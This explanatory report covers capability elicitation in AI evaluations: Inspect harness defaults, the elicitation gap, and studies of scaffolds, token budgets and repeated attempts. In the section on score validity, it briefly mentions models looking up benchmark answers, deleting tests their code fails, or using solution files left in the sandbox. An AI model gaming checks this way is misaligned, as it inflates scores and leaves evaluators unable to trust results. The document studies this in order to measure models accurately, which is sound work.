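# Capability elicitation skill and the limits of standardized AI evaluation harnesses

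## What is capability elicitation, and what does a standard harness supply?

Capability elicitation means adjusting a trained AI model or its setup so that a test shows what the model can do. Evaluators may rewrite the prompt, give the model tools, or train it a little further on relevant tasks. How well a model performs depends partly on these choices. It may fail a programming task when it has to answer in a single reply, but pass when it can run its code, read the error message and try again. Governments and AI companies use such tests to judge how dangerous a model might be and what safeguards it needs, so a score well below the model's real ability can lead them to a wrong decision.

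The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, having groups of model instances criticise one another, and adding a scaffold, which is code around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its context. The Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and adds that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. In *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union) says that elicitation should bring out ability at the level that matters for the evaluation's purpose, which need not be the highest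 the model can reach.

If elicitation is partly a craft, only people who have practised it may have the skill. A junior evaluator (someone who can operate the testing software but has little experience improving a model's performance) might then run the standard test correctly and still underestimate the model's capabilities. How likely that is depends first on how much elicitation the software does on its own.

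### From task to score

A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, runs it, records what happens and scores the result. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develop Inspect, a widely used open-source harness. It gives access to more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the Institute's *Inspect* overview. Each evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that produces an answer to each task, and a scorer that grades the answer. The solver can be a single call to the model or, for tasks that require action, a scaffold.

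The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* includes a worked example, a capture-the-flag exercise, which is a security puzzle where the player must find a string of text (the flag) hidden on a computer. Inspect starts an isolated Linux machine (the sandbox) and copies the puzzle's files into it. It then sends the model a prompt with the objective, the flag's format and an instruction to explore the system. It also sends descriptions of two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code.

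A model can only produce text, so it acts by writing a request for a tool. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and, as the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, passes each requested command into it. The output is then added to the conversation, and the model reads it before its next step. This cycle of acting and seeing the result is the ReAct pattern, the simplest common scaffold. The cycle ends when the model calls a submit tool with its answer or the run hits a limit. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the flag.

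Inspect writes all of this to a log. The transcript is the full record of messages, actions and tool results in one run, and the evaluator can open it in a viewer. A separate package supplies scanners, which use a second model to read each transcript and answer a question about it, such as whether the tested model refused the task. Scanners help when there is too much text to read by hand. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers ran ReAct agents in Inspect with nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten attempts each. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words.

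### What the evaluator still has to choose

The framework provides the sandbox, tool execution, logging, a set of scorers and a general-purpose ReAct agent, which the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* page documents in full. The agent's standard prompt, two short paragraphs long, describes the model as a helpful assistant trying to submit the best possible answer, instructs it to do some reasoning before each action, and names the submit tool. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the agent sends a message urging it to continue or submit. That message already reflects a small piece of elicitation knowledge, which is that models sometimes say they will call a tool and then don't.

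Here, a default run uses the framework's supplied scaffold, prompt and settings unchanged. The table shows what an evaluator gets from such a run, based on the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.agent* reference and *Options* page.

| Setting | Value if nobody changes it | How it can lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for the ReAct agent | None | The model cannot act on the machine |
| Submissions per task | One | A wrong first answer ends the task |
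| Retries after a content filter refuses | None | A borderline refusal counts as a failure |
| Full context window | The agent stops | Long tasks end halfway |
| Reasoning effort | Varies by provider and model | The model may think less than it could |
| Size of a tool's output | At most 16 KB | The model misses part of a long file |
| Token, time and cost limits | None, unless the task sets them | A tight limit cuts off a run that was going well |

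The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons through a problem before it replies. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write on a task before the run stops.

As the first row shows, the ReAct agent comes with no tools, so nobody can run it unmodified on a capture-the-flag task. Someone has to pick the tools, write the task prompt and set the limits. In a ready-made evaluation, the evaluation's author has already made these choices, and a junior evaluator who runs it unchanged relies on the author's judgement. That judgement may no longer suit a model released two years later.

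A single limit copied from elsewhere can greatly affect a model's results. The tutorial's example allows 30 messages per task, and Inspect counts the tools' messages as well as the model's. If every reply contains one tool call, the model gets about 14 turns, including the final submission. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, one version of the same exercise allows 300 turns. Neither figure is a recommendation. A task that reaches its limit is still scored, "nearly always" as incorrect according to the Institute, and only the log, not the headline result, distinguishes it from a task the model could not do.

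Inspect has a second built-in agent, for long tasks, with different defaults: three retries after a refusal, automatic compression of the conversation when the context fills up, a memory tool and a to-do list. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deep Agent* documentation reports no observed performance difference between this agent, the plain ReAct agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, on two difficult but shorter benchmarks, Cybench and Terminal Bench 2.0. The documentation gives no figures, so this is a practitioner's observation, but it suggests that an agent can lack many features without a large loss of score.

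### The elicitation gap

Let *e* stand for everything the evaluator chose: prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning effort, token budget, number of attempts. Let S(*e*) be the expected valid score under that elicitation, which is the average that many repeats would settle on, counting only successes that show the ability in question. Now fix an amount of effort, say two weeks of one engineer's time and a million tokens per task, and let S* be the highest S(*e*) that any elicitation within that effort would reach. The elicitation gap is

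G(*e*) = S* − S(*e*).

The evaluator's elicitation *e* is one of the candidates, so the best candidate cannot score below it. Hence S* ≥ S(*e*) and G(*e*) ≥ 0, and the expected score of any valid run within the stated effort is a lower bound on what the model can do. Allowing more effort only adds candidates, so S* can rise but not fall. A figure for the gap therefore means little without a stated level of effort.

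Nobody observes S* directly. Suppose a model scores 35% in a default run, and an engineer raises its score to 50% after two weeks of work. The gap is at least 15 points, and it could be larger because the engineer may have missed a better prompt. Measured gaps are therefore also lower bounds, with the same proviso about validity.

The proviso matters, and so does the word "expected". The bound holds for the average score and only approximately for the reported one, because Inspect runs each task once by default. On 40 tasks, a single pass can have a standard error of up to about 8 percentage points, so a lucky run may well score above S(*e*), and it may also score above S* if the gap between the two is small.

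Tuning adds an upward bias of its own. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best result on the same tasks has partly selected for luck, and partly fitted the prompt to those particular tasks. The remedy is to split them: a tuning set for improving the elicitation, and an evaluation set that nobody looks at until the final run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. (Its guide covers mainly question-and-answer tests and formally leaves agents out, though it says that its practices apply to many agent evaluations as well.)

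Some recorded successes don't demonstrate the capability being tested, and a score inflated by them doesn't establish a lower bound on that capability. A model may look up the benchmark's answers online, delete the test that its code fails, or find a solution file that someone left in the sandbox. The harness can also award marks wrongly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog*, a release of 6 October 2026 fixed two Inspect scorers that had given full marks whenever the target answer reduced to an empty string.

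Even an ordinary setting can break the bound on the wrong task. When Inspect allows three submissions, it grades each answer and lets the model try again if it was wrong. This is a reasonable way to represent an engineer who reruns the tests after each repair. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses at random without repeating an answer would average 75%.

Harness faults also push scores down. On 19 October 2026 the developers fixed a fault that had made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat tool calls after it had received a result. They did not report how much the fault had lowered scores. This looks like what evaluators call a spurious failure, one that has an easy general fix and is weak evidence of the model's ability. The fix reached users in one of eleven releases that month, so "the default" changes from week to week.

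### Best performance, misuse and ordinary use

A floor under S* is useful to someone who wants to know S*. Evaluators often want something else.

Some evaluators want to measure the best performance a model can achieve. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) aims for the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could reach, and acknowledges that its methods had a long way to go before it could claim to be close. For this purpose, the lower-bound argument applies without modification, and a default run is only a starting point.

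Others want to know what a given class of misuser could achieve. Misusers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can pay for. If the concern is an inexperienced person, the Institute suggests prompts that imitate the inexperience, perhaps taken from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. The relevant maximum is then the highest score that this class of person could elicit. An expert may use methods that a novice could not, in which case the expert's score is not a lower bound on what the novice could achieve.

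An evaluation that uses a weak scaffold can underestimate even an unskilled attacker. A novice can install Claude Code or a similar product, whose makers have already done much of the elicitation, and get a better scaffold than a hurried evaluator would build. Inspect can run several of these products in place of its own agent, so an evaluator can test this case directly.

A third target is typical use, meaning how the model performs for its users under their working conditions. This is an average over many ways of using the model, some of them clumsy. Elicitation still matters here because it can push a test score above or below that average. A badly formatted prompt can make the model look worse than its users find it, while extra attempts and a specially tuned prompt can make it look better.

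Suppose that the ReAct agent, with a shell, one submission and a moderate token budget, solves 30% of a set of security tasks. That score may be an adequate or even generous estimate of what a casual user would get, but it is probably somewhat low for a novice with a commercial coding agent. The same score is far too weak as evidence that a well-funded team could not exceed some danger threshold.

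Standard settings make models easier to compare, because a difference between two models is easier to attribute to the models when everything else is held constant. Elicitation can undermine that comparison. The Network wants scoring to be comparable in every case, but it is more cautious about standardizing prompts and settings, because a model's result on a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

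*Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing at the UK AI Security Institute. The lowest consisted of quick automated tests that took a few days, and the Institute had low confidence that they reached a model's most advanced capabilities. A concerning or surprising result triggered the next tier, in which people did bespoke elicitation by hand over one to two weeks. This is sensible triage as long as the quick tests err towards overstating capability. If poor elicitation makes the score too low, the result raises no concern and nobody looks further. The Institute listed false negatives from the lower tiers among its open questions.

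### Three propositions

The claim that standard runs by junior staff understate what models can do is really several claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the rest. They are:

1. Elicitation skill changes scores. With the model and the tasks held constant, a skilled person obtains a higher valid score than an unskilled one.
2. Defaults do not carry that skill. The supplied scaffold, prompt and settings leave out a substantial part of what the skilled person would add.
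3. The resulting error runs mostly downward.

When a new scaffold raises a model's score, the result shows that elicitation matters, but not that finding the scaffold took rare skill. Some changes to settings, such as raising the token budget, take no rare skill. The evidence that elicitation depends on skill is therefore weaker than it looks until someone separates the effects of skill from those of settings.

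The second proposition could be false while the first is true. Experts may once have been indispensable but have since written most of what they know into the software. A small example is the message that urges a silent model to continue. The UK AI Security Institute also remarks that it can be surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that beats plain ReAct across a diverse set of tasks. This is evidence against the second proposition for general scaffolds, but weaker evidence about tuning for one task or one model. But if much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully as rules, no default will ever contain all of it.

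The lower-bound argument applies only to valid scores, so it does not fully settle the third. An evaluator who doesn't read transcripts may miss that the model ran out of tokens and report too low a score, or miss that it found the answer file and report too high a score. Finding out which error is more common, and which is larger, takes evidence beyond the formula.

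## How much do scores change when the model stays the same and the elicitation changes?

Researchers who changed the elicitation but kept the model and tasks fixed have moved scores by anywhere from less than one percentage point to almost 30. The size of the change depends on the benchmark, the model and how good the original setup was. These experiments all compare setups rather than people, so any conclusion about skill has to be inferred from what each change involved.

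Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the effect in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published ways of improving a model after training, including prompting methods, tools and scaffolds. They converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", because five points gained on a maths test are hard to compare with five points on a web-browsing test. Let *f*(*C*) be the score of a model trained with compute *C* and used without any such technique. If a technique raises that model's score to *s*, its compute-equivalent gain is the factor *k* for which *f*(*kC*) = *s*. A gain of 5 means the developer would have needed five times the training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

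Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute a model would need to match the improvement from each technique applied after training. Most techniques were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and people tend to publish techniques that worked, so the average attempt at elicitation probably gains less than these figures suggest.

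### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more direct test and pre-registered it, which means publishing the hypotheses and the design before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace put five models through 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts at each question, under three scaffolds:

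- the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect's ready-made GAIA evaluation, left unmodified, which makes this a default run;
- a planner, an actor and a rater, where the model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then judges its own answer and can send it back for more work;
- a planner followed by an executor, where the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

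The table gives the Level 2 scores, with unfinished runs counted as wrong. The last column removes the runs that a software defect hit.

| Model | Default ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, executor | Best minus worst | Same, without defect-hit runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 points | 22 points |
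| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 6 points |

Starace's headline figure of 28 points for Opus depends on how one treats runs that a software fault cut short. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's software library did not recognise. The fault ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic models and none with the default scaffold, which reached the web through a different tool. At Level 2 it ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the planner, actor and rater. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus scores 69.8%, 14 points above the default. If they are left out, it scores 83.7%, 28 points above.

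Starace treats the larger figure as the corrected one, but it may be too high. The bug occurred after Inspect had compressed a long conversation and dropped web addresses that the model had visited earlier. Long conversations probably come from harder questions, which Opus would have failed more often. If so, the true gap is between 14 and 28 points. Handling this one bug differently changed the result by as much as changing the scaffold did.

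A bigger problem in interpreting the gap is that the scaffolds had different tools. Starace's default scaffold gave the model a web browser to operate, whereas the two planning scaffolds gave it a text editor and a search tool, which used the provider's own search service where there was one. Any comparison with the default therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, which share a set of tools, Opus's scores differ by only 4 points, or by 1 point without the runs affected by the defect. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The design can't show whether most of Opus's gain came from the better search tool, which takes a line or two of configuration, or from planning, which both of those scaffolds do.

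Even with the same tools, two models' Level 2 scores clearly differ between the scaffolds. Haiku, the smallest of the Anthropic models, scores 20 points higher with the planner, actor and rater than with the planner and executor, while Gemini scores 11 points lower. An evaluation framework that used either scaffold as its default would understate what one of these models can do.

The 6-point gap between GPT-5.5's best and worst scores across three scaffolds may be noise. A gap between best and worst can't be negative, so it tends to be above zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. When GPT-5.5's best scaffold is compared with the default, the 95% interval runs from almost 2 points worse to 13 points better.

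At Level 1, the default scaffold gave Opus its highest score, 83.0%, and tied for Haiku's highest. When runs affected by defects are excluded, other scaffolds beat it for both models, but by less than 3 points. At Level 2, the default was never the best scaffold, and it was the worst for four of the five models.

The study's numbers are hard to apply to ordinary evaluations, partly because Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off to save money. A model that cannot reason before it acts may gain more than usual from a scaffold that makes it write a plan. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level are incomplete. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

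The better scaffolds did not buy their scores with extra work. At Level 2 the default averaged 22 tool calls per run, against about 9 with the planner, actor and rater and 6 with the planner and executor. Gemini's best configuration was also the cheapest at that level, at roughly $0.23 per correct answer. (The tools may explain part of this too, since one search can replace several steps in a browser.)

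Starace's prompts for the two planning scaffolds are only a few sentences long, and a junior evaluator could probably have written them. Knowing which scaffold would help which model was harder. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but when defect-affected runs are excluded, Opus depended on it most of the three Anthropic models at Level 2. Starace also expected the planner-executor scaffold to have an advantage on questions with attached files, but it didn't. The planner-actor-rater scaffold was expected to beat the default on harder questions, but its advantage was clear only for Anthropic's models. The only prediction that held outright was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1.

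### Coding and office tasks

Earlier results on programming tasks showed a gap of similar size. *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes low from high elicitation. Starace reports from it that Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. In this benchmark, models try to fix real bugs from open-source Python projects. The difference of about 29 points is large, but it compares a weak setup with a strong one for a single model.

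Later comparisons on the same benchmark show smaller differences. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the comparison covered three scaffolds, and scores ranged from about 55% to 72%. The models and the weakest and strongest setups differ from those compared in 2024, so the smaller differences don't show that elicitation matters less now.

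OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems during training. A model that remembers a fix needs less help from its scaffold, so contamination may have shrunk the measured gaps between scaffolds. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a significant upgrade to Epoch's scaffold in February 2026. Scores from before and after that upgrade come from different elicitations, even when the model is the same.

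Rankings might be more stable than scores when the scaffold changes. In *Efficient benchmarking of AI agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and, according to Starace's summary, found that the order of agents stayed stable under scaffold changes that made their absolute scores hard to predict. Starace's own Level 2 results agree only if runs hit by defects count as failures, in which case only Gemini and GPT-5.5 ever change places. If those runs are excluded, Opus moves from third with the default scaffold to first with the planner, actor and rater. A mediocre scaffold therefore matters somewhat less to an evaluator who needs only a ranking, but it can still change the order when the models are close.

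An agent may also fail because nobody told it how its tools work. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services, and set agents 44 office tasks. They could separately add "skill" files that explain each service's commands and a prompt with ten general rules. With both additions, agents completed between 39% and 64% of the tasks, depending on the model and on the agent product that ran it. Without the skill files, agents made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. An agent can recover from a rejected command, so these errors don't necessarily lower its score. But a run full of them partly measures missing documentation, and is weaker evidence of whether the model can do the office task itself.

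Li and colleagues wrote the ten rules after sorting the recurring failures in 1,200 pilot transcripts. One rule is to process all the items, not just the first few. Writing the rules required judgment about what had gone wrong, but anyone can now paste them in. The pilot covered 40 tasks and the benchmark has 44, so the two sets probably overlap. If they do, the researchers tuned the rules partly on their own evaluation set, and the scores with full scaffolding are somewhat too high.

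### Raising the token budget

The simplest change is a larger token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured its effect on six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, across five benchmarks. It also included earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks. The main experiment used the same plain ReAct scaffold in Inspect throughout. Whenever a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model so that the run could continue beyond the model's context window. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether a submitted answer was right, and five times with only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

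| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain over the usual budget | Still rising at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly, for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | For a minority of models |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | For all six models |
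| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | No |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | Not given | 50 million | Not given | For all ten models |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | Not given | 100 million | Not given | For three of five models |

The two large gains vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on twelve problems. The small gains also need careful reading because, where the usual budget is a range, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from its upper end. For TerminalBench that end corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours, but the benchmark's median limit is 15 minutes, so on a typical task the usual setup stops much earlier than the table implies. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research programme, starts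 from a lower budget and reports a much bigger effect. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both results can be right, because raising a tight limit may help much more than raising a generous one.

Scores keep rising with larger token budgets most persistently in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Newer models made more use of the extra tokens than older ones.

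Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. Because the score rises with the logarithm of the limit, each additional step in the score at higher limits costs twice as much as the one before it.

An evaluator can check for a tight budget with a calculation that needs no insight into the model. Let y(T) be the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used T tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the growth that remains at the limit as

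g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose that 40% of attempts have succeeded by 25 million tokens and 43% by the limit of 50 million. Then g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the limit is too low to show what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as a plateau. Both values of y come from the same set of runs, because the logs record when each success happened.

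A plateau on this measure means only that more tokens do not help under this scaffold. HealthBench scores were the flattest in the table as tokens increased, but other changes affected them strongly.

### More attempts

In the same experiment, the models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though a run ended once a model submitted the same answer three times in a row. Scores rose from the first submission to the best on all five benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 if it was not.

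Not all of this is capability a user could access. McFadyen and colleagues credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct, even one that the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Counting any correct submission is a fair way to measure the threat from someone breaking into a computer, who can usually tell which attempt worked. But a patient given four different pieces of medical advice can't check them that way, so the quality of the best one is a poor guide to what the patient would end up doing.

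The evaluator can also divide the same budget among ten short, independent attempts and count a success if any of them succeeds. This raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where McFadyen and colleagues counted any above-median answer as a success for this comparison. On the other three benchmarks the gain was 6 points or less, and some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. The best division depends on the task and the model, but an evaluator needs only enough money to try both.

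### Long tasks suffer most from a fixed budget

A token cap that suits short tasks cuts off long ones. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Tokens rose with human time following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. AISI also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise faster than the fitted exponent allows and are only loose guides. AISI notes considerable scatter around the trend, and it had not yet published the full analysis when it described these results.

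The Last Ones, the simulated network attack in the table above, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete it with more.

High token use on such a task isn't necessarily wasteful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that spending can rise. Agents may be completing larger tasks, or they may be spending more relative to what a human would cost on the same task. AISI's trend is about larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do.

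The token cap therefore affects estimates of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. For the best current models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was also around 60% steeper at the higher budget. If the default cap stays fixed, evaluations will underestimate each new model by more than the one before, at least on tasks like these.

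In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. At that rate, the twentyfold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would be roughly equivalent to using eight or nine times the training compute, which is the scale Davidson and colleagues used. MIRI also finds that performance stops rising beyond some number of tokens, so the rate holds only below that point.

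### What takes money and what takes judgement

Larger token budgets, extra submissions, parallel attempts and switching reasoning on all require money or a changed setting. So does changing the provider that serves the model, which has one of the largest effects on record but isn't elicitation in the usual sense. Many companies offer access to the same open-weight model, and some serve it better than others. The Decoder reports that Epoch tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that it scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others. The causes included truncated replies and parameters that never reached the model. Choosing a reliable provider solves most of this. By comparison, differences in prompt wording and sampling settings between popular test libraries changed scores on that benchmark by about 6 points.

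An evaluator still has to notice that a setting needs changing, and published work often gives too little detail to help. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the five benchmarks in their main experiment and found that 42 did not state a token budget and 28 did not state how many submissions they allowed. A junior evaluator who wanted to reproduce a developer's setup often could not. The check for remaining growth partly addresses this, because it lets an evaluator calculate whether a budget is large enough.

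Choosing a scaffold for a particular model and writing rules from failed transcripts, as Li and colleagues did, are closer to design judgement. How much this judgement changes scores is much less certain. The closest to a clean estimate comes from comparing Starace's two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. At Level 2, their scores differed by 2 to 4 points for three of the models and by 11 and 20 points for the other two. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Nobody tuned either scaffold to a model, so an expert might have found more, and an evaluator with no expertise could have run both and kept whichever scored better on a tuning set.

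Tools fall in between. Swapping a browser for a search service is a small edit that may account for much of the 28-point gap, but somebody has to suspect the browser first. Repairs are similar. The version of Inspect that Starace used did not allow Google's search to be combined with other tools, and Starace had to patch the software to get Gemini's best score. That fault produced an error message. The Anthropic defect was easier to overlook, because the score was still a plausible 70% when the questions it affected were counted as wrong.

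On the evidence so far, the best-measured effects are ones that a better default or a larger bill would remove.

### Measured safety

Scores on safety tests seem to depend less on the scaffold. *Safety under scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six leading models in four deployment configurations, with a sample of 62,808. According to Starace, the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed constant. The format matters because a scaffold can change it, for example by turning a multiple-choice question into an open one, and the score may then change even though the model behaves just as safely.

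One plausible reason for the difference is that many safety questions test what a model is willing to say or do, which it can show in a single step, so better tools and a longer run help little. The result may not carry over to tests in which an agent acts over many steps and can do harm during them. In the office tasks of Li and colleagues, agents with full scaffolding took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of cases. An agent that keeps inventing commands may look safe mainly because it gets nothing done.

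## What does a skilled evaluator do that a default run leaves out?

After a default run, a skilled evaluator reads transcripts of the failed attempts, works out why each one failed, fixes what can be fixed and reruns the tasks. The harness does none of this on its own. UK AISI points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether someone could engineer the model to solve more tasks.

METR described the procedure in its March 2024 guidelines for evaluating agents that work on long tasks by themselves. The aim is to estimate what someone could get out of the model with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work first.

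### The elicitation loop

The loop runs on the tuning set. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of METR, describes removing all the spurious failures on the development tasks before running the test tasks.

The first batch can be small, perhaps twenty tasks ranging from easy to hard. METR's minimum for the agent at this stage is roughly a ReAct scaffold with a command line and a way to continue when a long task fills the context. Before interpreting any failure, the evaluator checks that the run itself worked properly, because an expired login can look like a weakness of the model. Microsoft's guidance on triaging failed agent evaluations starts with this check. The evaluator confirms that data sources, outside services and login tokens worked throughout, and if one didn't, repairs it and reruns everything.

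A skilled evaluator then reads transcripts, but nobody can read thousands of them, so the evaluator has to choose which to open. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, METR and several other bodies, suggests looking at tasks the model should have passed, tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and cases where the model solved a hard task but failed an easier one. It also recommends opening successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. The evaluator needs to read some transcripts in full, but only the beginning and end of others.

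For each failure, the evaluator forms a hypothesis about what went wrong. In a run that METR published from its tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the task was to recover a word from its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that can practically be reversed only by guessing. The model wrote a program to try combinations of up to five letters, ran it once and submitted "fence" without evidence. Several explanations fit. If the model assumed it had little budget left, a reminder of the remaining tokens would help. If the program stopped without a visible message, the tool needs repair. If the model didn't think of trying a list of English words, there is no simple fix.

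The evaluator then changes one thing and reruns. If three changes go in together and the score rises, nobody knows which to keep for the next model. In an experiment with GPT-4, METR (2024) improved an agent in stages and ran each version on 195 tasks that it had kept out of development. One stage added tools for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning and altered the prompt as well, so its effect can't be assigned to any of them. All the stages together raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. (An evaluator who only wants the highest score has less reason to separate the changes.)

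On a small tuning set, the score is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. With twenty tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, which can easily hide the effect of a useful repair. The transcripts are more informative. If the evaluator adds a reminder of the remaining tokens and premature submissions fall from seven runs to one, the reminder probably caused the drop, even if the score has barely moved.

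### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them and treats each class differently. "Patching" here means correcting a mistake by hand in one run and letting the model continue from there.

| Class | Definition | Examples | On the tuning set | On the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix works on nearly all tasks | The software cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix or patch every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
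| Real | No obvious fix, and more work may not help | The model misunderstands a difficult concept; it fails to use information from earlier in the task | Make a good-faith attempt to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | An easy fix for this task may hurt on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads one website | Fix the most important types without fitting the agent to these tasks, or decide to patch them | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to patch that type |

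The same symptom can come from any of the three classes of failure. Suppose a run stops at its token limit. If somebody set the limit wrongly, the failure is spurious. If the model spent its tokens on needless checking, the failure is a trade-off, because the same caution may help elsewhere. If the model misjudges how many tokens an approach will need, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low, METR counts the failure as real. An evaluator has to read the run to find out which of these happened.

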